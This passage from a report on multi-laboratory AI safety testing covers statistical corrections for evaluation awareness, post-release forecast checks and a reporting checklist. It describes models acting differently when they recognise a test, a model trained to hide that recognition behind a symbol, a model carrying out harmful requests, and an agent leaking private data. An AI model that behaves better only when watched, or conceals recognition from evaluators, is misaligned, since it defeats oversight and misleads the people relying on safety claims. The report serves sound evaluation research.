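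Reducing the first laboratory's recognition from 0.2 to 0 would therefore add 1.8 percentage points, giving an estimate of 10.0% when the system never recognises the test. Raising the second laboratory's recognition from 0.8 to 1 would subtract 1.8 points, giving 1.0% when the system always recognises it. If each laboratory made 500 runs, the 95% interval for the 10% estimate would be about 7% to 13% from chance alone.

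The estimate also depends on measuring recognition correctly. In the table, the true values are always 0.2 and 0.8.

| Error in measuring recognition | Measured values | Estimate if never recognised | Estimate if always recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 and 0.8 | 10.0% | 1.0% |
| Both laboratories measure 0.1 too little | 0.1 and 0.7 | 9.1% | 0.1% |
| Both laboratories miss half | 0.1 and 0.4 | 10.0% | −8.0% |
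| Only the second laboratory misses half | 0.2 and 0.4 | 13.6% | −13.4% |

If both laboratories measure 0.1 too little, the correction stops too early and gives 9.1%. Nothing in the result looks wrong, so the laboratories may never notice the error.

If both laboratories miss half of the runs in which the system recognises the test, the estimate for unrecognised runs is still right, because halving the recognition rates leaves a rate of zero unchanged. But the estimated failure rate at full recognition is −8.0%, which is impossible. A negative rate is a warning that the laboratories are missing recognition or that the model doesn't fit. Chance could explain a rate slightly below zero, but would be unlikely to explain −8.0% with 500 runs at each laboratory.

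The case in the last row could occur if the second laboratory saw only summaries of the system's reasoning. The negative rate is again a warning sign, and this time the estimate for unrecognised runs is also wrong.

Like the recognition model, the calculation treats recognition as all or nothing and assumes the same two failure rates everywhere, so the versions must be equally difficult and tempting. It also assumes that recognition causes the difference in behaviour and that the system rarely mistakes real use for a test. If the system made that mistake 5% of the time, its expected failure rate in ordinary use would be 9.55% rather than 10%.

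The assumption about cause is probably the least safe. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025), an early version of Abdelnabi and Salem's paper, reports that the open model QwQ-32B carried out harmful requests in 16.4% of the cases where it recognised a test and 38.8% of the others. But when the researchers used steering to change the model's recognition of tests, they found no significant effect on how often it carried out these requests. Requests that were obviously fictional were more common among the recognised cases, which may explain part of the gap. A correction based on the gap alone could therefore have been badly wrong.

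Using versions of the test that the system recognises at different rates helps because it gives five points instead of two. With 120 runs of each version and recognition rates of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the estimate would again be about 10%, with an interval of about 6% to 14%. If the points don't lie roughly on a line, the laboratories shouldn't use the correction. They also can't use it if the system recognises every version equally often, because there is then no line to fit.

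### Checking the forecast after release

The most direct check is to compare the laboratories' forecast with what the system does for real users. Williams and colleagues fixed their graders before looking at the results for GPT-5.4, then ran the same graders on real conversations. They also compared earlier models this way. Across 60 pairs of a model and a kind of misbehaviour, the predicted and real rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most predictions were within a factor of two to five.

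This comparison comes too late to prevent harm at release, and it needs the developer's cooperation. It also raises privacy questions. OpenAI used only conversations from users who had allowed it, removed identifying details and published only overall rates. A test laboratory could have the developer run an agreed grader and report the rates, while an evaluator inside the company checks that the developer does this properly.

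A difference between the forecast and the real rate still needs interpreting. Rates of misbehaviour often varied more during one model's life than from one model to the next, partly because OpenAI updated the models' instructions. Using the same grader before and after release keeps the comparison consistent, but both figures will omit misbehaviour that the grader can't detect. Anyone can run open models privately, so there may be no records to check.

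### Objections to these measures

One objection is that developers may train models not to mention tests, which could hide recognition instead of removing it. The experiment with the special symbol shows that this is possible. On a set of reasoning problems, the original model mentioned that it was answering a test question in 44.5% of runs. After the training, it did so in 11.0%, but put the symbol in 63.2% of its answers. The researchers deliberately trained this behaviour, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary training has the same effect.

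Ideally, developers should not train against a system's statements that it recognises a test, and they should disclose it if they have. Laboratories should then rely less on these statements and more on varied and realistic tests. Laboratories also need to avoid hiding recognition themselves. Souly and colleagues point out that an auditor that keeps returning to an earlier point in a conversation and trying again may end up with a version in which the system still recognises the test but the auditor can't see that it does.

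Deceptive tests may also affect later models. If test transcripts enter the training data, a later model may learn what tests look like, or become suspicious of real users with unusual problems. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites work suggesting that models trained on information about evaluations may score as safer without mentioning a test. Laboratories can label their transcripts so that developers can filter them out, and use real records in place of some invented material. These measures only partly solve the problem, because models also learn from public research papers about test design.

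Another objection to secret tasks is that other people can't check the result. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose three levels of disclosure for safety claims in conference papers. Authors publish everything needed to repeat the test if this is safe. If it isn't, independent reviewers examine the material in confidence. If that is impossible too, the authors can mention the result but can't use it to argue that a system is safe enough to release. This seems a fair compromise, since it keeps dangerous material private without giving unchecked claims the same weight as checked ones.

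The two-part design also allows some replication without the original tasks. The coordinating body can publish the limits for the varied part, along with a few retired tasks. Outsiders can then write their own version and see whether their result falls within the reported range. In some ways this is a stronger check than repeating the same tasks, because it also tests whether the result holds under new conditions.

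### What a multi-laboratory report should state

*STREAM (ChemBio)* includes a checklist, much of which applies beyond chemical and biological tests. A report from several laboratories should combine it with information about recognition and about differences between laboratories:

- **The system:** the exact version, the test dates, the active safeguards and the access that each laboratory had.
- **The question:** what counted as a failure, and what result would have changed the conclusion. The report should also state whether the laboratories wrote this down before the test.
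- **The fixed core:** each laboratory's result, the number of runs, the uncertainty and any exclusions.
- **The varied part:** the limits on what could change and the result for every version, including the worst.
- **The grading:** who or what graded the runs, and how closely the human and automated graders agreed.
- **Recognition:** the rate for each laboratory and version, the method of counting, and whether the laboratory saw the system's full reasoning. The developer should state whether it trained the system not to mention tests.
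- **The correction:** the failure rate before and after any correction for recognition, with the assumptions.
- **Shared parts:** any supplier, environment or grader that several laboratories had in common.
- **Withheld material:** what the report leaves out, why, and who has checked it independently.
- **Disagreements:** any differences over what the results mean, and how long the laboratories had to consider them.
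- **Follow-up:** when someone will compare the forecast with the system's behaviour after release, and who will do it.

For the agent in the example, the main finding might be that it leaked private data in about 2% of runs in the shared test, but in 2% to 9% depending on the version. The report could give an estimate of 10% for unrecognised runs, with an interval of 6% to 14%. It should add that the interval covers only chance variation, and that errors in measuring recognition could move the estimate further.
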